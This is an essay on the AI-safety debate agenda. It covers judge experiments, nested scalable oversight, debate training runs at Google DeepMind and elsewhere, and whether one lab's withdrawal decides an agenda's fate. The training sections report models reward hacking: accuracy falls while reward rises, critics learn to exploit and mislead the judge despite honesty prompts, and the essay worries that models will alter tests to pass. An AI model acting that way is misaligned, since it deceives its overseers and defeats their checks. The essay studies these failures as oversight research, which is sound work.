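In 2019 Irving and Askell guessed that debate works only if judges are above some threshold of ability. The later experiments make this more plausible, at least for models. Gemma-3-4B and the other small models in the 2026 study lost accuracy after reading debates, and the smallest judge in Elasky's study gained nothing. A judge as strong as the debaters also gains little. Kenton and colleagues found that debate worked best for judges in between, although they and Elasky's group each tested only a handful of models. People don't fit the pattern neatly, since debate helped members of the public even though Claude Opus 4.5 presumably knew far more than they did about the ten subjects.

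The important question for safety is what happens as that gap widens. Khan and Kenton both found that judges became more accurate as the debaters grew stronger, although the effect was smaller in Kenton's study. Both studies tested a narrow range of debater strength.

In 2025, Joshua Engels and three colleagues studied the wider question using four games between an overseer and a stronger system: debate, the party game Mafia, a game of planting and finding backdoors in code, and a war game. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the chess scale on which a 400-point lead gives the stronger side odds of ten to one. They also studied nested oversight, in which a weak system supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of the results, nested oversight succeeded most often in debate at a given gap in ratings. But success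 became rarer in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. A developer would therefore need to keep each step in the chain small and know how large it is.

Taken together, the experiments suggest that hearing both sides helps judges when it gives them something new that they can check for themselves, such as a quotation, a counterexample or an input that breaks a program. When judges have to follow reasoning they could not have produced, the gains are smaller and less consistent, and very weak judges may be worse off. Debate also seems to protect judges from being misled better than consultancy does, though part of that advantage comes from assigned consultancy being a weak baseline.

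### Beating a baseline, or being right

Researchers disagree about how good a result must be for debate to count as working. Barnes called for very reliable answers in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post announcing their protocol. She objected that looking for a significant margin requires many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed. A few weeks earlier he had told Jacob Pfau, his colleague at UK AISI, that this high standard set Barnes's experiments at OpenAI apart from some later ones.

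A high standard of accuracy lets researchers learn from a few debates that go wrong. By rough calculation, ten careful debates can be enough to refute a claim that judges are right 99% of the time, because two wrong verdicts out of ten would happen by chance less than once in 200 attempts if the claim were true. Confirming the claim takes about 300 debates without an error. To reliably detect a difference between 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy, a researcher needs about 200 trials of each. Barnes and Christiano found obfuscated arguments in this way, from a few long debates that went wrong. Most of the debates in the later studies were probably too short to contain such an argument.

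There is also a case for the lower standard, because developers must choose among available methods, and one that beats RLHF is worth having even if it is often wrong. Michael assessed progress partly by comparison and partly by calibration, since a judge who knows when he is unsure can avoid serious mistakes. Kenton and colleagues also wanted more than a win over consultancy. They wrote that strong evidence for debate would be a clear win over a judge answering alone, or even a draw with a judge who had read the article, and they found neither.

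The case for the higher standard is stronger when debate is used for training. A judge who is wrong at random 12% of the time may do little harm, but one who is consistently wrong on the same kind of question gives debaters a weakness to exploit, even if both judges have the same overall accuracy.

Letting judges abstain is a possible compromise, which Bowman proposed for the NYU and Anthropic programme. Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy at every confidence threshold for counting a verdict. Carro's group found that 61.3% of its human judges' verdicts after a debate were right. Counting only verdicts given with at least 85% confidence raised this to 75%, but excluded more than 70% of all verdicts. The debates were short and the judges had no training. Neither result is close to what Barnes asked for.

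Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, objected to both standards. They argued that the judge's accuracy is the wrong measure if the aim is alignment, and proposed one based on the scores that the AI systems receive. A protocol might reward honesty on average even if it is often wrong, or reward lying on the few questions that matter even if it is usually right. They tested their measure only in a small demonstration, on debate, consultancy and a third protocol they called propaganda.

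New debate questions may help more than new measures. Irving hoped UK AISI would build datasets to look for obfuscated arguments. Pfau suggested showing debaters a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and asking whether the proof relies on a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence there, which makes this a hard test for protocols that need plenty of it.

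### Who could run these experiments

Few of these experiments needed the resources of a large lab. Michael's group used students from a university debate team. Elasky and his co-authors, two of them at Palaestra and one independent, paid for theirs with a grant from Coefficient Giving and computing credits from Thinking Machines, an AI company. Researchers based mainly at the University of Buenos Aires collected the 507 human judgements and more than 75,000 from models, with money from a Brazilian research centre and credits from Anthropic. Khan and colleagues ran a larger study. Two of its main authors came from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, and Anthropic staff also took part.

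Kenton's study, which used five million model calls, was the one most suited to a company, though a well-funded institute could have afforded it. OpenAI could also have continued running experiments with human judges after 2020, since these mostly need patient participants and good questions.

Outside groups can test only the models that companies release, so they can't study more capable debaters. In Michael's view, models are still not very good at judging or debating, and improving them would take many people and a great deal of feedback, which outside groups can't easily provide. He expected debate to need the kind of investment that RLHF now receives, and thought that the organisations with the most people and computing power might be best placed to make it.

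## Training models through debate

A model rewarded for convincing a judge may become more convincing without becoming more correct, a danger that experiments with judges alone could not measure. Training debaters also takes much more computing power than running debates, so a large lab should have its greatest advantage here.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one language model to play both sides of a debate. As Alice, the model receives a mathematics problem, reasons privately and writes a solution. As Bob, it reads the solution and writes a critique. A weaker model then judges eight separate times whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she earns a reward of 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. Reinforcement learning makes higher-reward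 moves more likely in both roles, while the judge stays the same.

In a longer debate, it is harder to tell which statement led to the verdict. Kenton's group picks one turn at random, generates the debate up to that point once, and then samples several alternatives for that turn. Each alternative leads to its own verdict, so the group can see which was best.

As in the 2018 proposal, only Alice's first answer matters once the model is in use. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in their blog post on the study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Bob is there only to make the reward accurate. They would consider the method to be working even if he lied, provided Alice's answers end up correct. This is a narrower aim than in 2018, when Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would be the best strategy for both debaters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they use debate in training,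 rather than simply running debates between finished models, because models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, whereas training can start before they have any such tendency.

### Reading questions at New York University

Ansh Radhakrishnan trained debaters with reinforcement learning at Anthropic in 2023. Kenton and colleagues called his results promising in their 2024 study, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) noted that his training had not significantly improved the judge's accuracy. Their paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, was the first to report that such training could.

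They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate QuALITY questions about stories hidden from the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Before any consultancy training, the judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. The team therefore fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts from earlier experiments.

The debaters first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates. Next, the model wrote two speeches at each of its turns. For each speech, the team averaged the judge's final confidence in the speaker's side over the debates that continued from it. The model was then trained to prefer the first speech with probability σ(7r₁ − 7r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two averages and σ is the logistic function. For averages of 70% and 50%, this probability is about 80%. The team collected 7,512 such pairs in each of two rounds of training.

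The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% for the version that had only imitated transcripts. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when fully trained debaters argued than when the imitators did, although training had not rewarded debaters for the judge's accuracy. Consultants also became more convincing with training, but the judge became no more accurate when judging them.

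| What the judge read | Right answers, averaged over all stages of training |
|---|---|
| One consultant defending an assigned answer | 68% |
| Two consultants, one for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
| The same two consultants, judged side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of debate's lead over ordinary consultancy came from the judge hearing a case for each answer. Being able to reply to an opponent added only about two points, and debates with a single turn, in which nobody could reply, did as well as debates with two. This fits poorly with the 2018 argument, which depends on refutation. Training against an opponent did seem to help, though. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the imitator did, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself. The debaters' success also carried over to GPT-4o, a judge they had not trained against, much better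 than the consultants' did.

As in other hidden-information experiments, the debaters' only advantage was having read the story, and here the judge was the more capable model.

### Mathematics on a small budget

The NYU debaters defended answers that the experimenters had assigned, so training could not improve the model's own answers. In 2026 Lennie Wells and three colleagues, including Jacob Pfau, removed this restriction by having a proposer solve a competition mathematics problem and a critic attack the solution. They worked through the MATS programme and used open models, training Qwen3-30B-A3B with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. A run of 100 steps with 512 debates each cost about $250.

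The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the small judge, debate did better than training a proposer without a critic but worse than training it on the known answers. When the debaters' own model was the judge, the methods did about equally well, because that judge could already mark solutions almost perfectly.

The critics also learned to exploit the judge. In the longer debates, the small judge became much less accurate after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge's accuracy fell in the same way, but more slowly. The proposer kept improving, probably because correct solutions were still more likely to be accepted than wrong ones. If a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution still receives four times as much reward on average.

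Wells's team called the results signs of life. The results came from a single random seed, and the team had put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts. Kenton and colleagues added that Qwen could already solve most of these problems. They think Wells's team limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, to leave it room to improve.

### Less reward hacking at Google DeepMind

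Kenton's group used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as might happen if a developer used its previous model to supervise the next one.

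The baseline was RLAIF, in which the same judge read Alice's solution without a critique. Another run used an answer-checking program to provide the reward and served as an approximate upper limit.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique (debate) | 4 | 74.7% |
| Program that checks the answer | 1 | 77.3% |

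Debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and checked answers, a gain of only two points. Kenton and colleagues estimated a 99.9% probability that debate was better, but conceded that this is too high because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

They thought what happened after accuracy peaked was more important. Under RLAIF, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its scoring instead of doing the task better. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This is useful because a developer without known answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't tell when to stop training.

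They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect marking and 0 for marking unrelated to the truth. Let TP and TN be the numbers of correct solutions the judge accepts and wrong ones it rejects, and let FP and FN be the numbers of wrong solutions it accepts and correct ones it rejects. The coefficient is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

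Suppose the judge accepts 65 of 70 correct solutions and 15 of 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is then about 0.49. If it accepts 25 of the wrong ones instead, the coefficient falls to about 0.15, although the judge is still right 70% of the time. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily under RLAIF and held up for much longer under debate.

One form of manipulation appeared in about 90% of Alice's solutions when RLAIF training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. Late in debate training, Alice no longer used it but still skipped steps. Some of debate's stability may come from slower learning, since the team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and trained Alice on only half of each batch. A baseline that learned as slowly would probably also have taken longer to find the judge's weaknesses.

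Bob exploited the judge as well. In preliminary runs he won almost every debate, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that accuracy collapsed. The team prevented this by limiting his critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Telling him to be honest didn't prevent it. When one prompt instructed him to confirm correct solutions, he learned to attack them anyway, because his reward depended on Alice losing. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. But the word limit also stops Bob from explaining subtle errors in detail, and those are the errors a weak judge most needs help with.

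### What the judge and the critic can contribute

Elasky and colleagues, who did no training, had found that one critique helped a judge as much as a full exchange, and Kenton's group found the same with its standard judge. Kenton's group then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. With the weaker judge, letting Alice reply to Bob helped, and the model became almost as accurate as it had with the standard judge and a single critique. So the back-and-forth that OpenAI left out of its critique methods may matter more when the judge is much less capable than the debaters.

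Kenton's group also tested the worry from 2018 that training might go in circles, by matching each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Bob improved for about the first quarter of training and Alice for about the first 40%, and after that there was no clear cycling.

The team also trained Bob separately on known answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. A better critic may therefore help little if the judge responds too weakly or inconsistently to its arguments.

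Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. A 2026 experiment by Dewi Gould and four colleagues, including Pfau, imitated training by sampling many answers and choosing the best. Adding a critic improved accuracy on ten programming questions, but optimising the critic added little. In the DeepMind study, by contrast, a fixed critic did no better than RLAIF, though that comparison was preliminary. Wu (2026), in *RLAC*, likewise found trained critics more effective than fixed ones in a related method for writing text and code. Actual training is a better test than sampling, which can only find behaviour the model already shows fairly often.

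No one has yet shown that the newer theoretical protocols work in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) at Harvard tried prover-estimator debate on QuALITY with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% in the smallest model, and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claim it was defending. Guan and Hou blame both scale and a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can learn. Their evidence doesn't separate the two, since their models were small and their debates shallow. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory.

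### Whether anyone uses it

No developer appears to have said publicly that it trained a released model through debate, but companies disclose little about training, so one may have done it. Still, the DeepMind results give no reason to use debate for mathematics, where a program that checks answers works better. Debate training also takes more steps than RLAIF. Alice and Bob may interfere with each other's learning when they share one model, and using separate models would double the memory needed.

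Debate would be more useful for tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research or summarising long documents. None of these debate studies trained a model on such a task. Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to try, perhaps using a more powerful model in place of the missing answers to measure the results. They expect developers to rely increasingly on AI judges, because people can't read millions of tokens of an agent's work quickly enough to reward it. They also fear that a model rewarded for cheating, for instance by altering the tests that check its code, may learn that the end justifies the means.

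The October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* raises doubts about using weaker AI models as judges in automated training, though it did not train its debaters. DeepMind's training with a weak judge still improved a model's mathematics. The two results are compatible if errors in mathematics are easier to point out than errors about little-known facts. Tasks without answer keys may be more like questions about little-known facts, which would make those questions the more important test.

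Eight years after debate was proposed, only one training comparison at a large lab has favoured it, and that comparison used problems whose answers were already known. OpenAI's withdrawal can't explain all of the delay, since language models could not debate well until about 2023. OpenAI still gave credits to the NYU project, which used an OpenAI model as its judge. Harri Edwards, who co-wrote OpenAI's paper on prover-verifier games, also worked on the debate training study while at Google DeepMind. OpenAI now uses AI judges to reward its models during training, so it may face the same reward hacking that debate reduced in DeepMind's experiment.

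## The argument from debate's survival to the limits of a lab's power

The history of debate seems to support an argument about how much power one AI company has over a research agenda:

1. OpenAI withdrew from debate by 2021.
2. Debate survived.
3. If one lab's withdrawal decided what becomes of an agenda, debate would not have survived.
4. So one lab's withdrawal does not decide what becomes of an agenda.

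The argument is logically valid but proves less than it seems to. Debate's survival shows that a lab's withdrawal doesn't always end a research agenda, but it doesn't show whether withdrawal usually does. Withdrawal can also delay an agenda, shrink it or change its aims without ending it. OpenAI withdrew from amplification at about the same time, and amplification did much worse, so someone who knew only that case might draw the opposite conclusion.

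OpenAI also withdrew only partly. It kept single critiques, ran a small test of debate in 2022 and later paid into a fund that supports work on it. It did nothing to stop others either, and because it had published both the method and its worst known problem, anyone could continue the work. OpenAI would have had more power over debate if it had kept the work secret or owned the only models that could run it. The case therefore shows what happens when a lab stops working on a published idea, which is a fairly mild use of its power.

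### What survived

"Survived" could refer to the name, the people, the core idea or a record of new results.

| What might survive | Debate | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| The name | Researchers at Google DeepMind, UK AISI and several universities used it after 2021 | Mostly a label for past work |
| The people | Irving continued, while Christiano, Amodei and Barnes moved to other work | Christiano chose another problem, and most of Ought's staff moved to a product |
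| The core idea | One model has a reason to expose another's errors, though some studies drop the exchange or the contest | Copies of a model often share a task, but without repeated training on human judgement |
| New results | Theorems, experiments with judges and training runs since 2022 | Almost none since 2021 with the original aim |

Use of the name "debate" is the weakest evidence that the agenda survived. Elasky's group called its method debate although its critic was free to agree with the solution, and OpenAI's CriticGPT used part of the idea without the name. New results are better evidence, because someone has to fund them and they can show whether an agenda deserves more work. Philosophers of science have proposed ways to judge whether it does.

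### Progress and pursuit

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher, judged whole sequences of theories instead of single ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that each sequence, or research programme, has a hard core of claims that its researchers refuse to give up. It also has a protective belt of further assumptions, which they change when a prediction fails. When a planet strayed from its expected path, for example, astronomers kept Newton's laws and looked for another body pulling on it. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing.

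The terms "hard core" and "protective belt" fit debate loosely, because it is a way of supervising AI rather than a theory of nature. Its hard core is the claim that a contest before a weak judge favours the truth. Its protective belt includes the assumptions about the debaters' computing power, the judge's mistakes and the rules of the exchange. Obfuscated arguments threatened the core, and researchers responded by changing the belt. Their guarantee that the honest side wins now applies only when its argument is stable.

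Lakatos's earlier work on mathematics helps in judging whether this was progress or retreat. He studied the conjecture that polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, satisfy V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube satisfies the formula, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame does not. Mathematicians can rescue the conjecture by limiting it to solids without holes, but this also excludes some solids with holes that obey the formula.

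Requiring stability has a similar drawback, because it rules out some long proofs whose errors the debaters could find. But Li and colleagues showed that some such restriction is unavoidable as long as researchers treat human judgement as a black box. The restriction therefore taught researchers something about the problem as well as rescuing debate.

The experimental record is mixed. The 2018 proposal implied that judges would do better as debaters became more skilled, a surprising prediction, since people usually worry about persuasive machines. Khan and colleagues later confirmed it for questions about stories. But the chance to reply to an opponent, which was central to the 2018 case, added little in several studies. By Lakatos's standard, debate has probably been progressive since about 2023, though only modestly.

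The quiet years before that don't count heavily against it, because Lakatos thought a degenerating programme could recover. But the same defence could be made for almost any agenda, including amplification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality* points out that Lakatos gave no way to measure degeneration and did not say when it becomes fatal.

Another philosopher, Larry Laudan, distinguished between accepting a research tradition and pursuing it. He thought scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most problems and pursue the one that is solving them fastest. By this rule, OpenAI could reasonably have dropped debate in 2021 without deciding it was wrong, since RLHF was making much faster progress. UK AISI could likewise pursue debate in 2025 without accepting it, and its staff acknowledged they were not close to a proof that it works.

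Laudan's rule depends on how one counts problems. The encyclopedia's example is explaining the motions of the planets, which could be counted as one problem or eight. RLHF had solved many problems in which people can judge the answers, but debate was meant for problems in which they can't. Researchers who cared only about the problems debate was meant for could have pursued it in 2021 by the same rule.

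Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised the rule for pursuit, with particular attention to cognitive science. The debate case suggests a further difficulty. How fast an agenda solves problems depends partly on how many people work on it. Even if a lab has found nothing wrong with an agenda, withdrawing its researchers slows progress, and the slower progress can persuade others that the agenda isn't worth pursuing.

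### Why survival may mislead

People write about debate partly because it survived. If an agenda disappeared, a historian would find no recent papers and might never hear of it. Amplification is a useful second case, but its name is also well known. Even if the two were a random sample of agendas that labs had dropped, one survivor out of two would be consistent with a true survival rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%, at 95% confidence.

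The institutions that took up debate were also unusual, since Google DeepMind is another rich lab and UK AISI belongs to a government. Perhaps an agenda that one company drops survives only if another large institution adopts it. The best evidence against this is the work that NYU began in 2022 without anyone from OpenAI's debate team. Palaestra, the Buenos Aires group and the Harvard researchers also published debate experiments without any known tie to that team.

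However, these groups were less secure than the large hosts. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online count of safety organisations, lists Samuel Bowman's alignment group at NYU as having about five staff and closing in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic also both gave credits for some of these experiments, so groups outside OpenAI's team weren't always independent of AI companies.

Irving links several of the hosts, since he worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and UK AISI in turn. One person can matter a great deal in a field this small. Christiano said in his 2021 question-and-answer session that he would be only a small part of the effort to advance AI even if he worked on it full-time, but was a much larger part of the work he would be sad to see neglected. Still, debate research did not depend entirely on Irving. DeepMind's work continued after he left, and three theorists who had not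 written the prover-estimator paper found and repaired the error in its main theorem.

OpenAI's withdrawal may also have delayed research on debate. Weak models explain much of the delay in experiments between models, but they don't explain why nearly three years passed before the first guarantee for debaters with limited computing power, since that result needed no model.

The later work on debate also differs from the work OpenAI stopped. OpenAI's last experiments used long debates about physics and required very reliable verdicts. Most later experiments have used shorter debates and tested whether judges do better with debate than with some baseline. DeepMind's training study had a narrower aim than the 2018 proposal. Few people have continued OpenAI's work in the sense of rerunning its experiments. The theorists have a better claim to be the successors to that work, because they worked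 directly on the problem that Barnes and Christiano left open.

### Three alternative histories

Without Irving, NYU's debate experiments would probably still have gone ahead, since none of its researchers depended on him. Progress on the theory is more doubtful. OpenAI's team had published the obfuscated arguments problem for anyone to solve, but the first guarantee for limited debaters came from a group that included Irving.

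Others might have filled the gap if Irving had not been there. When asked to imagine that his research had harmed the long-term future and to explain how, Christiano thought the most plausible way was that he had crowded out people who would have done better work on alignment. The same could be true of Irving, but there is little sign that anyone was ready to take his place. Without him, debate would probably have become a way of testing judges, with much less theory behind it.

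Without DeepMind or state money, most of the experiments with judges could have continued, since few of them needed the resources of a large lab. Outside groups would have struggled to repeat DeepMind's training study with a Gemini model. Theorists need little computing power, but they do need funding for their salaries.

A philanthropist might have done so. The largest one, then called Open Philanthropy, was already funding alignment research by 2024. But Irving believed at that time that most of the research he wanted to do belonged in an AI company, so he might not have asked. A small non-profit also probably couldn't have drawn as many economists, cognitive scientists and mathematicians to alignment questions as the UK's fund did.

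If OpenAI's debate team had stayed, it would still have had to deal with obfuscated arguments and models that couldn't argue well. Christiano wanted to return to theory in any case. The team's main advantage would have been early access to GPT-4, which might have let it test debates between models before outsiders could.

If all the debate researchers had been on OpenAI's Superalignment team when the company disbanded it in 2024, the agenda might have suffered far more than it did in 2021. Instead, researchers in several other places were working on debate by 2024. The departures may have slowed the work at first and made it harder to stop later.

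### Who has the staff, papers, computing power and money

A lab can do more damage to a research agenda by abandoning it if the lab holds most of the resources the agenda needs. There are only rough estimates of how much labs hold for alignment work as a whole, and none for debate.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. It places 90 of them, or about 15%, at four companies: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. UK AISI had 50, more than any of these companies.

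These numbers are probably too low, especially for the companies. The count used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations, and their websites to estimate staff. It listed 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre, but a commenter from there put the true number at about 18. He also expected the method to miss many researchers whose organisations don't describe themselves as working on safety. Jacob Hilton estimated that OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers in 2022, twice the 2025 figure.

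*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. Six American universities produced 795 of them and five companies produced 383, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities. The sample omits independent institutes and covers much more than alignment, including bias and reliability in use. It still suggests that outsiders do much of the work while the leading companies have more influence over what other researchers read. When a leading company drops a topic, attention to that topic may therefore fall by more than the company's share of the papers.

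The companies' advantage is much larger in the newest models. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. However, Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and that the leading labs together probably used less than half. Alignment researchers can't afford most of the rest.

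Only a small part of a lab's computing power goes to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish how they divide their computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power from 13 to 20 July 2026, while research led by AI used about 12%.

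In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for far more, at least a third of AI research and development budgets, to go to safety and ethical use (cited in Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell from capability research, so a company's own estimate of how much it devotes to safety depends on where it draws the line. Data from one week at one company is also weak evidence.

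No comparable figures are available for what the labs spend on alignment. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone as the US government spent on non-defence academic AI research, $1.5 billion. Neither sum is for alignment. Independent alignment research has much less money, even with Resolution's $160 million grant, and few funders. Coefficient Giving paid for both Resolution and Palaestra's experiments, so its withdrawal might now hurt debate more than OpenAI's did.

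A lab's power therefore depends on the kind of work. A lab has little control over theorists, who can work anywhere that pays them, only slightly more over experiments that use released models, and much more over the training of the newest models. OpenAI described a similar division of labour when it announced its grant to the UK fund. It wanted independent teams to explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap".

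### A fairer sample of dropped agendas

One way to test the argument would be to compare many agendas that labs have dropped. OpenAI's history provides a few more cases. Most of its interpretability researchers stopped working on the subject after Chris Olah left for Anthropic, but interpretability is one of the three largest categories in the 2025 staff count. For debate, amplification and interpretability, what each founder did next predicts the outcome better than OpenAI's withdrawal does. RLHF is the exception, since it kept growing at OpenAI after Christiano left. But four cases from one company, chosen because people remember them, could easily mislead.

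A better study would start from lists made before anyone knew which agendas would last, such as the December 2020 overview of 11 alignment proposals. For each agenda, the researchers would record whether a lab had worked on it, when the lab stopped, where the agenda's authors went and how much computing power the work needed. Five years after the lab stopped, they would check separately for the agenda's name, people, core idea and new results. They would also need a comparison group of similar agendas that labs had kept.

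If labs determine whether research agendas survive, the agendas they drop should do much worse than those they keep, even when the founders continue the work elsewhere. If founders matter more, agendas should survive when their founders take them to new jobs. But labs may drop agendas because they are already failing, which would make withdrawal look more harmful than it is. Looking separately at withdrawals that followed a reorganisation or a budget cut would help, since these are weaker evidence about the quality of the research.

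The study would also need about 46 agendas, 23 in each group, to reliably detect a fall in survival from 80% to 40%. The 2020 overview has only 11, and many of them build on amplification, so they are not independent of one another. Researchers would have to add agendas from other labs' publications, and perhaps from industries such as pharmaceuticals, where companies often abandon lines of research that others can take up.
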